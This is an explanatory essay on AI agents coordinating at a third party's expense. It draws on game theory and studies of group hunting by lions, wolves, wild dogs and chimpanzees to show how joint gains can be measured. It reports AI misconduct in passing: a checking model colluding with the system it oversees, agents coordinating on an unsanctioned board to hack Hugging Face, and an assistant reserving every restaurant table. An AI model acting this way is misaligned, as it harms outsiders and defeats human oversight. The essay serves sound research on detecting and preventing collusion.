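# When AI agents coordinate against a third party who is not in the game

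## Players, outsiders and what counts as collusion

AI agents are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Two or more of them may do better together than apart, and sometimes their gain is a loss for a person or organisation that takes no part in their interaction, such as the buyers in a market where the sellers' software keeps prices high. The stag hunt is a standard model of cooperation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both hunt it, but either can get a smaller meal alone. The stag is not a player, so the model gives it no payoff.

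The story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a hunter deserts his post to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) assigns a payoff of 4 to each hunter if both hunt the stag, 3 to any hunter who goes after hare, whatever the other does, and 0 to a hunter who tries for the stag alone. The table below keeps his payoffs, replaces the hare with berries so that the safe choice hurts no animal, and adds a column for the stag. The stag's loss of 10 is an invented figure.

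| What the hunters do | Hunter A | Hunter B | Hunters' total | Stag | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gather berries | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A hunts alone, B gathers | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both hunt | 4 | 4 | 8 | −10 | −2 |

Going from berries to the hunt lifts the hunters' total from 6 to 8 and drops the total for everyone from 6 to −2. Any loss to the stag greater than 2 would make the hunt a net loss, since 2 is all the hunters gain by it. Yet nothing in the stag's column bears on what a hunter will do. Put −1 there, or −1,000, and each hunter faces exactly the same decision. (Adding up the columns assumes that a unit of loss to the stag counts as much as a unit of meat to a hunter. With buyers who overpay, where both sides of the sum are money, that is easier to accept.)

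The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both players hunt and one where both gather. In each, neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Gathering yields 3 whatever the other player does, while hunting yields 4 if the other hunts and 0 if it gathers. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on trust. A player who thinks the other will hunt with probability *p* expects 4*p* from hunting, so hunting is better only when *p* is above three quarters. As Skyrms points out, a player who thinks the other equally likely to hunt or gather will gather. The stag is therefore better off the less the players trust each other, and anything that helps them trust, such as a way to exchange messages, is bad for it.

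The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the same point with people. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers each of two arrested robbers freedom for testifying against the other. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both stay silent, they get token sentences and the prosecutor loses the robbery case. According to the same entry, much of the recent literature looks for conditions under which the players would cooperate, which are the conditions the prosecutor would want to prevent.

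When the prisoners play only once, mutual silence is not a Nash equilibrium, because each would gain by confessing. Repetition can change this. In Skyrms's example, each player gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect (confess, in the story). If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Two players who cooperate until the first betrayal, and defect from then on, can expect 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 each. A player who always defects against such a partner gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 7, and so does worse than by cooperating. Two players who always defect can expect 5 each, and a player who starts out cooperating with a permanent defector can expect 4. The choice between these two strategies is again a stag hunt, with one equilibrium that is better for both players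 and another that is safer. Sellers who set prices in the same market day after day are playing the repeated game.

### Rewards, policies and language models

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward, a number the training program computes from what happened. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) contrasts simple games, where a player cooperates or defects in one move, with games that unfold over time, where cooperation and defection are whole policies. Hunting in the second kind of game is rarely a single action, because a software hunter has to approach, wait for its partner and cut off an exit. A Nash equilibrium among such agents is a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent could do better by changing only its own.

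The stag's missing column has a direct counterpart in training. If an agent's reward does not fall when someone outside the game loses, nothing in the training pushes its policy away from causing that loss. The agent need not be hostile to the loser, or even have any information that the loser exists.

A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, that is given a goal and a set of tools and acts over many steps. Its goal usually comes in words rather than as a table of payoffs. The model has also learned from human writing, in which people often care about third parties, and its developers have trained it further to behave acceptably. An outsider's loss may therefore affect what the agent does even when its instructions don't mention the outsider. How much is an empirical question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)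 describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and weaker at games where two players must settle on the same option but prefer different ones. The first finding is less reassuring when outsiders are counted, because prisoners who cooperate with each other do so at the prosecutor's expense.

Experiments on people don't suggest that human habits would protect the outsider either. In *Coordination with third-party externalities*, Bland and Nikiforakis (2015) had players coordinate without talking while their choices affected a third person. Players were more willing to give up earnings to spare that person a large loss than a small one. But when their own incentives pulled the other way, many seem to have ignored even large losses, and some who had shown concern for others in a simpler allocation task played as if they were selfish once they had to coordinate.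 In *Conspiracy against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2021) had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated more in a version where each defection added to a public good, even though their cooperation then hurt the public. Sociological theories about social ties would predict this, since they hold that an outsider who gains from a quarrel draws the pair together. Training on human text may not give a model the same tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid it.

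### Three kinds of outsider

An outsider is a person or body affected by the agents' actions who has no move in their interaction and whose interests do not count in their rewards. Outsiders differ in how their loss relates to the agents' gain. We can tell them apart by asking how much of that gain would remain if the agents had to compensate the outsider in full, or if someone found a way to avoid the loss.

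In some cases, the players' whole gain comes from harming outsiders. Hunters gain nothing if they spare the stag, and sellers who collude to raise prices would have no extra profit left if they refunded the buyers. In such cases the reward itself leads agents towards the harm, and agents that get better at their task will do more of it.

Regulators, prosecutors and graders (the people or programs that score the agents' work) are obstacles. The agents benefit when an obstacle fails at its job, but their gain comes from elsewhere. Many arrangements for keeping AI safe also involve obstacles of this kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that these arrangements rely on AI systems not cooperating with one another. For example, one system may attack another during training to expose its faults, or check its work on behalf of a human supervisor.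 If the checker cooperates with the system it is checking, the supervisor is an outsider, and so is everyone who relies on the supervisor's verdict.

Some outsiders are bystanders, whose loss earns the agents nothing. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can pick one later and cancel the rest. This harms the restaurants and other diners, although the user only wanted to keep their options open. A single assistant can cause this harm, and a group that divided up the bookings could cause more.

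The remedy needed depends on the outsider's role. Agents can often avoid harming a bystander without giving up much, so a modest penalty for the harm may be enough. When the outsider is the source of the gain, the penalty has to exceed that gain, which in the table means more than 1 for each hunter. An outsider who is an obstacle poses a different problem, because it is often the body that would have to impose the penalty.

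### When a coalition is collusion

A coalition is two or more agents whose actions depend on one another and together gain them more than acting separately would. Designers want many of these coalitions to form. A coalition they did not want is called collusion, and definitions of collusion differ on what has gone wrong.

Hammond and colleagues give the broadest definition, which is that AI collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They start from the ordinary meaning of collusion, secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, typically in breach of a law, a rule or an ethical standard, and show why it is hard to apply to AI. It is hard to ascribe an intention to collude to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover the conduct. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, which the parties agree on through messages, from tacit collusion, which they reach without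 messages, but this distinction may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from humans. Two agents can even make matching decisions without exchanging messages because of a common cause, as copies of one model might. Hammond and colleagues also include agents that never had a reason to compete. If the agents' interests already agree, but on something people do not want, they are "jointly *misaligned*". The definition covers the risks well, but it does not specify who has to find the cooperation unwanted, which matters because the members of a cartel want to cooperate.

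*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a far more exact definition. It notes that collusion is usually taken to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together and a mutual benefit at others' expense, and it keeps only the last, since the harm is the same with or without the other two. The definition applies to games in which several agents act repeatedly and each sees only part of the game. Let π be a reference set of policies, π′ an alternative set, and *U*(π) a given player's payoff under π. The alternative is *weakly collusive* if there are at least two colluders, all with *U*(π′) > *U*(π), and at least one victim, with *U*(π′) < *U*(π) for every victim. It is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria.

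With berries as the reference outcome, the stag hunt meets the stronger condition because each hunter's payoff rises from 3 to 4, the stag's falls from 0 to −10, and both outcomes are equilibria. Silence in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is only weakly collusive against the prosecutor, because each prisoner would gain by breaking it. In Skyrms's repeated version, it becomes strongly collusive. The distinction matters in practice because strong collusion can sustain itself once it has begun, while weak collusion needs something else to sustain it.

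One drawback of the definition is that victims must be players in the game, so the stag has to be included as a player with nothing to do. Another is that the weak form covers a good deal of honest business. Two firms that team up on a better product and win a rival's customers satisfy it. It lacks any reference to what the agents were supposed to do, which the usual definition in economics includes. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives that definition as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms, for an advantage at the expense of others.

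In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) object to the benefit condition because applying it requires knowing each agent's utility, and they doubt that language models have a coherent one. Their example is the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Rose, Cullen and colleagues argue that the hack left no agent worse off, and none obviously better off except as measured by the goal OpenAI had set, and that the harm to Hugging Face was what mattered. They add that an agent may be a victim at one moment and a colluder at the next, and that agents which never communicate are coordinating rather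 than colluding.

Rose and colleagues say that a group of two or more agents colludes when its members have communicated and then all take a harmful action. Outside parties, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. Agents can communicate through intermediaries or by observing each other's earlier actions, so pricing algorithms that follow each other's prices would count as communicating. Ideally, the communication would also have to cause the harmful action, but an investigator can only establish that by rerunning events with the messages removed. This is often impossible, so Rose and colleagues accept correlation instead.

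That definition is sensible for someone checking logs for collusion that has already happened. It will sometimes wrongly count agents that talked about one thing and did harm separately, and it will miss copies of a model that act alike without observing one another. It is less useful for predicting whether agents will collude, because it leaves out benefit, and the prospect of gain is the main basis for a prediction. Rose and colleagues do keep some notion of benefit, since they treat the collusive action as beneficial in terms of a goal. "Benefit" can simply mean more reward, more money or more progress on an assigned task, with no claim about what an agent wants. Collusion is then coordination that benefits its members at the expense of others and departs from what the members were supposed to do. People outside the coalition judge the expense and the departure.

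### Questions from group hunting

Biologists who study group hunting are in much the same position as someone watching AI agents from outside, because neither can observe intentions. They ask instead whether an animal eats better in a group than alone, who gets the meat, and whether the hunters adjust to one another or just happen to chase the same prey. These questions apply to software with little change, and the prey is fully an outsider. The comparison fails on how rewards are shared, because a carcass feeds only so many animals, while a designer can give every agent the full reward for the same success.

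Judging a given set of agents starts with whether they gain more by acting together than separately. The second step is to look at how they divide the gain, because a coalition can gain as a whole without every member gaining. The next questions are whether agents trained by reward actually learn to join, how much buyers lose in simulated markets when they do, and whether language-model agents behave the same way. Markets that already use pricing algorithms, and incidents in which agents joined forces against an outside organisation, show how far the laboratory results hold elsewhere. The last step is to find changes to the rewards or the rules that keep the coalition from forming.

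## Checking whether joint action beats separate action

Several predators running at the same herd can look like a team even if each is hunting for itself. In *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?*, Busse (1978) questioned the prevailing view that chimpanzees catch monkeys through collective action, and biologists have argued about the same point in other species ever since. Whether hunters adjust to one another is a separate question from whether they eat better together. Lions that coordinate closely may still get less meat each than a lone lion would, and wild dogs may eat more regularly because they are in a pack, even if they ignore one another during the chase.

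### Levels of joint action

Christophe Boesch and Hedwige Boesch, who studied chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, proposed a scale in 1989 that many field studies still use. It has four levels:

- *Similarity*: the hunters direct similar actions at the same prey, but their actions are unrelated in time and space.
- *Synchrony*: they also relate their actions in time, for example by starting when another hunter starts.
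- *Coordination*: they relate their actions in both time and space, for example by closing in from different sides.
- *Collaboration*: they take different roles that complement each other, as when one drives the prey and another blocks its escape.

Animals that chase different prey don't reach even the lowest level. The scale is appealing largely because an observer can apply it to video or to tracks on a map without knowing what any animal intended. But the observer needs evidence that one hunter responds to another, so ten programs that probe a website in the same minute don't count as synchronised if a timer started them all.

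The scale describes the form of a hunt, but not whether hunting that way benefits the hunters. A coordinated attack may fail as often as a solo one. Hunters that ignore one another may also do better in a group, because prey fleeing one hunter can run into another. *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* (Garg, Deng and Mobbs, 2026) describes such gains as a by-product of each forager maximising its own returns. According to Boesch (2006), biologists have offered a similar explanation, by-product mutualism, for lion and cheetah populations where group hunting brings no direct benefit to every hunter.

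### The independent-hunter baseline

A group of hunting animals will usually succeed more often than a single animal even if none of them cooperate, because the group makes more attempts. Suppose each animal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* animals fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the null model, the success rate we would expect if the animals hunted at the same time but separately. Only success above this rate is evidence that the animals help one another.

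The table takes *p* = 0.2 and a prize worth 100, which the hunters split equally.

| Hunters | Success if independent | Average share each | Joint success needed to match hunting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 18 | 40% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 16.3 | 60% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 14.8 | 80% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 13.4 | 100% |

Two independent hunters succeed 36% of the time, nearly twice as often as one. But each gets 18 on average, compared with 20 alone, because sometimes both efforts would have succeeded, but there is only one carcass to share. Hunting together and splitting equally is better than hunting alone only if the joint success rate exceeds *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of hunters and *p* is each hunter's chance of success alone. For two hunters, that threshold is 40%. Independent hunters after one prize always succeed less often than the threshold. A pair that succeeds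 38% of the time gains something from cooperating, but both members would still do better hunting separately.

The rule also limits the size of a coalition. Success can't exceed 100%, so with *p* = 0.2 a sixth hunter makes it impossible for everyone to match what they would get alone. If a lone hunter succeeds more than half the time, two hunters can't both gain by working together. Hunters that rarely succeed alone could gain from much larger coalitions. This assumes that the prize stays the same size and that a lone hunter could use the whole of it. If two hunters can bring down an animal worth 300, they get an average of 54 each with a 36% chance of success.

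The prey's chance of escape falls from 80% to 64% when a second hunter arrives, even though the hunters act independently and each gains less than before. Evidence that agents act separately therefore doesn't show that an outsider is safe from them.

Some well-known figures are less impressive when compared with the baseline for independent hunting. *Prey depletion and the effect of group size on cooperative hunting* (Creel, Goodheart and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies in which groups outdid lone hunters. Lions in the Serengeti succeeded in 37 of 249 solo hunts (15%) and 82 of 273 group hunts (30%). Two lions hunting independently would succeed about 28% of the time and three would succeed 38% of the time, so we would expect the success rate to roughly double even without cooperation. Spotted hyenas hunting wildebeest calves in the Ngorongoro Crater succeeded 15% of the time alone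 and 74% in groups. Matching that group rate would take more than eight independent hyenas, so the hyena figures are much better evidence of teamwork unless the groups were very large.

The formula assumes that *p* is the same on every occasion, a weakness that matters again with software. If one prey animal in five is lame and any hunter can catch it, while the rest outrun everyone, a lone hunter succeeds 20% of the time. Two independent hunters do no better, because they succeed or fail on the same animals. If a real pair then managed 30%, comparing that with the formula's 36% would hide the benefit of cooperation. Variation in difficulty always makes the true baseline lower than the formula's result, so a researcher needs a separate *p* for each kind of prey.

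### When a member should do its share

Hunting takes energy and carries a risk of injury, but an animal in a group can often leave the hunting to others and still eat. Craig Packer and Lore Ruttan call this cheating, and other biologists call it free riding. In 1988 Packer and Ruttan used game theory to work out when an animal would cheat, and the later studies of lions and wolves largely test their predictions.

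A simplified version of the argument needs only one inequality. Let *Hₙ* be the success of *n* active hunters, *V* the value of the prey and *c* the cost of taking part, and suppose everyone present gets an equal share. With *n* − 1 companions already hunting, the last animal gains by joining in, rather than watching, only if

(*Hₙ* − *Hₙ₋₁*) × *V* / *n* > *c*.

The bracketed term is how much an extra hunter raises the group's chance of success. With independent hunters, *p* = 0.2 and *V* = 100, the second animal adds 16 percentage points, and its own share of that improvement is worth 8. The third animal's share is worth 4.3 and the fourth's 2.6. If an animal loses 4 by hunting, the fourth should stand by. If *p* is 0.6 instead, the third should also stand by, because its share is worth only 3.2 when its two companions will probably succeed anyway.

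Hunting together is stable when no member would do better by leaving or by standing by while the others hunt. *Cooperative hunting in lions* (Stander, 1992) summarises Packer and Ruttan's results as showing that cooperation is not advantageous when lions catch a single animal per hunt, and that some members of larger groups may cheat. A single carcass has to feed the whole group, but when a hunt can end in several kills, an extra hunter can add to the food. Packer and Ruttan's models also predict more cooperation when a lone hunter seldom succeeds.

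Low solo success means a companion could help a lot, but not that it will. If *p* is 0.01 and the hunters are independent, a second animal adds less than one percentage point, and the inequality fails at any substantial cost. Cooperation becomes worthwhile when animals that rarely succeed alone do much better together, or when the prey is so large that even a small improvement in the odds is enough.

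Some prey may be catchable only by a minimum number of hunters. *Beneficial laggards* (Boza and Számadó, 2010) models this case with groups of five and a threshold of two to five active hunters. A member's effort then matters only when the group would otherwise be exactly one hunter short. Higher thresholds led a larger share of animals to cooperate, although below a threshold of five the stable populations generally still contained both cooperators and laggards. When individuals competed only with other individuals, cooperation vanished if it required too great a sacrifice or if too few animals cooperated at the start. When every member is needed, the game is a stag hunt with more players and has the same problem of trust.

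### Lions

The evidence on lions fits the prediction about solo success fairly well. Scheel and Packer (1991), in *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, measured how much each lion took part in 64 communal hunts of four prey species in the Serengeti. They used a statistical model to classify each lion's behaviour as refraining from the hunt, conforming (hunting actively in a group whose members all behaved alike) or pursuing (hunting actively in a group whose members behaved differently). Lions refrained more often when the prey was warthog, which seems easier to catch, and less often when it was zebra or buffalo. Males refrained more than females. Cheating fitted best among the explanations Scheel and Packer considered.

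Stander found something very different on the open plains of Etosha, in Namibia. Between 1984 and 1988 he followed four prides, mostly at night, and recorded the position of each lioness in 486 coordinated hunts. Some lionesses, the "wings", circled the prey, while the "centres" waited for it to come to them. Individual lionesses kept to preferred positions but also adjusted to one another. In 145 hunts by the same two lionesses, the position of one depended on that of the other, apparently so that the prey stayed between them. Another lioness moved to the left wing more often when the one that usually hunted there was absent. These hunts count as collaboration on the Boesches' scale, and the adjustments are evidence that the lionesses responded to each other.

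Coordinated hunts also succeeded more often, 27% of the time against 14% for a mixture of solo hunts and group hunts where every lioness stalked straight at the prey. Lone lionesses succeeded in only 2.3% of hunts. Lionesses at Etosha hunted in groups of 3.6 on average, and that many hunting independently would have managed about 8%. The rate expected from independent hunters stays below 27% for groups of up to eleven. Solo hunts were rare, so the 2.3% is uncertain, but it would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion. A more serious doubt is that nobody assigned lionesses to hunt one way or the other, so they may have coordinated when the prey was well placed for it. However, in the pride Stander observed most, hunts succeeded 17% of the time when more than half the lionesses were in their preferred roles and 7% when fewer than half were, and the difference remained after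 he allowed for group size.

Stander cites figures showing that lone lions in parts of East Africa succeed in 11 to 29% of hunts, so a Serengeti lion has less need of help and more reason to let others do the work. *Fission-fusion group dynamics and cooperative hunting*, a 2025 paper in *Ecology Letters*, supports this contrast. Its abstract reports little evidence that Serengeti lions hunt cooperatively, except when their prey is Cape buffalo.

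Etosha also shows how easily an observer could mistake a useful member for a free rider. Wings stalked an average of 320 metres, while centres stalked only 30 and spent much of the hunt lying down. Serengeti lions that refrained also stalked very short distances. But in the pride that Stander knew best, the centres made 34 of the 60 captures for which he recorded the role, mostly by ambushing prey fleeing from another lioness. Effort alone is therefore a poor measure of contribution, and an observer has to check what would have happened without the animal, or at least who made the catch.

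The fact that animals live in groups also doesn't show that they do better by hunting in groups. Packer, Scheel and Pusey (1990), in *Why lions form groups*, found that when prey was scarce, female lions did best either alone or in groups of five or six, and that group size made no significant difference when prey was abundant. More recently, John Fryxell's team used 12 years of radio-collar data to model why Serengeti prides of more than 20 lions persist. The best explanation was that prides split up to hunt and regroup for other benefits, such as raising cubs and defending territory (Hughes, 2026, *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions*).

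### Wolves on elk and bison

Yellowstone National Park allows a closer test, because the same population of wolves hunts prey of very different difficulty. MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, used 469 encounters with elk and 94 wolves that they could recognise individually. They divided each hunt into attacking, selecting one elk and killing it, and looked for a group size at which the effect of an extra wolf changed. Up to about four wolves, each addition raised the odds of completing a stage by roughly 45%. Beyond that, success levelled off. (The result for killing is weaker than the others, since a model with no effect of group size fitted those data almost as well.)

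The individual records suggest that success levels off because wolves stop trying rather than because they get in each other's way. A wolf became less likely to perform each task as the group grew, and for selecting and killing the decline began at about the size where the group's success levelled off. The decline was fastest for killing, the most dangerous stage. Wolves with no pups to feed held back more than breeders did in attacking and killing. Wolves also attacked and selected less readily in a large group of good hunters than in one of poor hunters, whereas interference would have the opposite effect. Larger groups took no longer to complete a task. The wolves were not taking turns either, because a wolf that had done a task earlier in the day was more likely to do it again.

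Bison are larger and more aggressive than elk. A single wolf captures a bison in about 1% of attempts, compared with 14% for elk. MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, repeated the analysis on 239 encounters with bison. The chance of capture rose until the group reached about 11 wolves, with a plausible range of 9 to 13, and may have kept rising after that. For elk, the corresponding range was 2 to 6. MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues did not track individual effort in the bison hunts, but they infer from the groups' success that wolves in the same population kept contributing in much larger groups when the prey was harder to catch, as Packer and Ruttan's models predict.

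Neither study compares success with the independent-hunter baseline, but the published figures allow a rough comparison. For elk, starting at 14% for one wolf and compounding the gain per added wolf gives about 33% for four wolves. Four independent hunters would reach 45%, and breaking even would take 56%. For bison, the same calculation gives about 23% for eleven wolves, against 10% for independent hunters and 11% to break even. Wolves therefore seem to achieve more together than separately when hunting bison, but not elk. Both gaps are within the margins of error, and elk surely differ in how easy they are to catch, which lowers the true baseline. Still, the finding that success rises with group size up to four is weaker evidence of teamwork than it sounds.

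Capturing a bison also means only biting and holding it. Most captured bison got away, so the 23% is not the rate at which wolves got a meal. It also doesn't measure how much each wolf ate. *Effect of Sociality and Season on Gray Wolf (Canis lupus) Foraging Behavior* (2011) found less food available per wolf in larger packs.

### Why the wild dog studies disagree

African wild dogs have a reputation as the most cooperative hunters, and two of the main studies of them seem to contradict each other. Scott Creel and Nancy Creel (1995) observed 905 hunts and 404 kills by packs in Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve. Larger packs succeeded more often, chased over shorter distances, were more likely to kill several animals at once and took larger prey. Packs with fewer than nine adults mostly killed impala, at about 32 kg each, while larger packs most often killed wildebeest, at about 93 kg. Net energy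 per dog rose with pack size.

For *Additive opportunistic capture explains group hunting benefits in African wild dogs* (2016), Hubel, Myatt and colleagues put GPS collars with motion sensors on all six adults of one pack in northern Botswana. The collars recorded 1,119 high-speed chases, averaging less than half a kilometre. A dog's chance of a kill per chase was 15.5% and showed no sign of rising when others ran too. In 40% of the chases that involved at least three dogs, most or all scattered in different directions. In the rest, they ran the same general way but without clearly dividing into roles, and the vast majority of runs did not end with all the dogs in one place. Hubel and colleagues concluded that the dogs were chasing separate prey and then sharing whatever any of them caught. Hunting this way ranks below similarity on the Boesches' scale.

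They also found that the pack's success grew with the number of dogs running, but not beyond a baseline of *n* × *p*. That baseline is the expected number of kills if the dogs hunt independently. But they scored a group chase as a success if at least one dog made a kill, and the chance of that for independent hunters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five dogs, the first formula gives 78% and the second gives 57%. A pack that succeeded 70% of the time would therefore seem merely additive by their standard, even though it did better than independent hunters would. The comparison alone can't rule out some mutual help, so the case against coordination depends mainly on the tracks.

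By the break-even rule, a pack that doesn't exceed *n* × *p* gives its members no more per chase than they would get alone. Sharing can still be worth it because one dog can't eat a whole impala, and Hubel and colleagues point out that prey of this size feeds several dogs with little loss to any of them. Sharing also makes meals steadier. At a 15.5% success rate, a lone dog fails in about 85% of its chases, but if six dogs each chase independently and share, the pack goes hungry only 36% of the time.

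The studies probably disagree mostly because the prey differed. In the Botswana study area, more than 80% of what wild dogs kill is impala, which one dog can catch, so a second dog does better to chase another impala than to help with the first. The larger Selous packs turned to wildebeest, where extra dogs can help with the same kill. Habitat matters too. The classic accounts of long joint pursuits come from open grassland, while the Botswana pack lived in mixed woodland, where a dog can't see far and chases are short.

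The studies also measured different things. Creel and Creel observed packs of many sizes and counted prey size and the length of the chase among the benefits. Hubel and colleagues compared chases by one to six dogs within a single pack, using collars that could not identify the prey. They inferred kills when dogs stayed put for at least five minutes while the others gathered. Every chase with more than four dogs included an injured female, a heavily pregnant one, or both, so these chases are weak evidence of what a large healthy group can do. Collars on 18 dogs from 13 other packs showed similar daily distances, and the four that also recorded runs showed similar speeds. But no other pack had collars on every dog, so nobody knows how those 18 dogs moved in relation to their packmates.

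Later work by Scott Creel makes the prey explanation more convincing. Creel and colleagues (2026) examined 346 kills in two Zambian ecosystems where poaching has thinned out large animals, and found that larger packs did not kill larger prey. Large antelope made up about 2% of kills by packs with nine or more adults, whereas wildebeest had made up 47% of kills by packs of that size in Selous. Motion sensors on 16 dogs showed that members of larger packs moved more and spent more energy, though the effects were small. Creel and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of large prey, but note that wildebeest were never common in one of the two areas. Even where large packs have an advantage, it has limits. In *Achilles' heel of sociality revealed by energetic poverty trap in cursorial hunters*, Rasmussen, Gusset and colleagues fitted an energy model to data from 22 packs and found that the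 net rate of intake peaked at 10 dogs.

Wild dogs therefore gain from hunting together only when the available prey is hard enough to catch, and large enough, to reward more than one hunter, so a single study can't measure a fixed gain.

### What to measure in AI agents

An assessor of AI agents can copy the biologists' measurements and can also run experiments. The assessor can measure solo success by giving one agent the task many times, and joint success by giving the same task to the group. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), for example, varied the number of simulated predators from one to three. The assessor should hold the total budget of time and computing constant, or at least report it, because four agents with four times the resources of one may do better for that reason alone.

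The independent baseline needs the most care. Agents built on the same language model tend to fail on the same problems, so the formula will exaggerate what they could do separately. A better method is to run the agents side by side, without letting them communicate or see each other's actions, and count how often at least one succeeds. If that isn't possible, the assessor can apply the formula to each task separately and average the results. The sample also needs to be large. With 100 runs, a success rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it from 36%. Reducing the error to one point takes roughly 2,400 runs.

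Return per member is what each agent receives minus what it puts in. Averaging this across agents can hide the fact that one agent is doing the work for the others. To find free riders, the assessor can remove one agent at a time and see how far joint success falls. An agent that sends few messages or takes few actions may still be contributing, for example by waiting in ambush.

Suppose one agent completes a task 10% of the time, four isolated agents complete it 34% of the time, and four agents that can communicate complete it 37% of the time. If the four communicating agents split one fixed reward, each does worse than it would alone, because the group would have to succeed 40% of the time to break even. Agents that could choose would then have reason to work separately. If each agent instead receives the full reward whenever any of them succeeds, each does far better than it would alone.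 The outsider's risk is 37% under either reward rule, and cutting off communication would lower it only to 34%.

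## Checking how the gains are divided

A troop of baboons at Gilgil, in Kenya, hunted regularly as long as its main hunter was also its top-ranking male. The others joined in and got only scraps. Then he lost his rank, and the new top male stole everything he caught. The hunter gave up, the others did too, and the troop soon stopped hunting altogether. *Cooperative Hunting Roles among Tai Chimpanzees* (Boesch, 2002) retells this case from Strum's 1981 account. The division of the meat had changed, but nothing suggests that the prey had become harder to catch.

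An equal split can have a similar effect without any theft. Suppose again that each hunter succeeds 20% of the time, independently of its partner, and that the prize is worth 100. Each animal that hunts now loses 10, whether or not it succeeds. One animal is already hunting, and a second can join it or idle. If they always split the meat equally, the idler gets 50 in 20% of cases, which is worth 10 on average. By hunting, it would raise the pair's success rate to 36% and its own average share to 18, but it would keep only 8 after the loss. So it free rides, and the risk to the prey, the outsider here, stays at 20% instead of rising to 36%.

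A modest change to the split reverses the idler's choice. If it gets less than 40 of the 100 its partner catches, it expects less than 8 and does better to hunt. A group can therefore keep its hunters by feeding them noticeably better than its free riders, without starving the free riders.

### Meat for hunters at Taï

Chimpanzees in the Taï forest hunt red colobus monkeys in trees 40 to 50 metres high. Boesch tabulates 326 hunts from Taï, of which 274 were group hunts, and the hunters took complementary roles in 211 of those. At Gombe, in Tanzania, 31 of 86 hunts were group hunts, and the hunters took complementary roles in only 6 of those.

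*Cooperative hunting in chimpanzees* (Boesch, Boesch and Vigilant, 2006) traces the difference to payoffs that Christophe Boesch calculated in 1994. At Taï, hunters gained more than bystanders, after costs, when three or four chimpanzees hunted. At Gombe, bystanders generally did as well as hunters, and did better when five chimpanzees hunted. Each of these tests used only eight pairs of values.

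Gombe chimpanzees have little reason to hunt together, even if bystanders get nothing. The trees there are only about 15 metres high, and a lone hunter succeeds in half its attempts. By the break-even rule, two such hunters splitting one carcass would have to succeed every time to match what each gets alone. The sharing rule at Gombe may therefore not explain why chimpanzees there seldom team up. Boesch and colleagues think that the difficulty of the hunt shapes the sharing rule. Where hunting is hard, the meat has to go to the hunters or they will stop cooperating. Where it is easy, the owner can give the meat to allies, or a dominant male can take it. That seems plausible, but a comparison of four populations isn't enough to confirm it.

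Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, studied two other groups in the Taï forest more than 20 years after the original observations there. They saw 143 hunts, of which 80 succeeded. Lone hunters succeeded 16% of the time and groups 61%, though the figure for lone hunters comes from only about 20 hunts. Excluding the chimpanzee that made the catch, 97% of hunters who begged for meat got some, compared with 70% of bystanders who begged.

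Samuni and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 331 observations of 32 chimpanzees at 53 kills. After allowing for age, rank, sex, the size of the prey and several other factors, taking part in the hunt multiplied the odds of getting meat by about 48. That number is much less exact than it looks. Hardly any hunter went without, so the data set no useful upper limit, and the lower end of the interval is about 8. (The raw percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 14.)

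A rule that still feeds 70% of the bystanders can be enough to discourage free riding. In the example with two animals, refusing the idler three times in ten cuts its return from 10 to 7, which is less than the 8 it would get by hunting. The cost of 10 in that example is invented, so the example doesn't show whether the rule is enough in practice. The example also assumes that hunters and bystanders get pieces of the same size, but Samuni and colleagues did not compare the sizes.

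Boesch estimated how much each animal ate after a successful hunt by timing how long it ate. Hunters who made the catch appear only in the first row of the table, whatever their role.

| Part played in the hunt | Observations | Average minutes eating |
|---|---|---|
| Made the catch | 139 | 58.6 |
| Ambushed, predicting both the prey and another hunter's effect on it | 17 | 54.3 |
| Ambushed, climbing the right tree before the prey arrived | 70 | 44.8 |
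| Ambushed, waiting below until the prey arrived | 86 | 27.3 |
| Watched | 314 | 27.8 |
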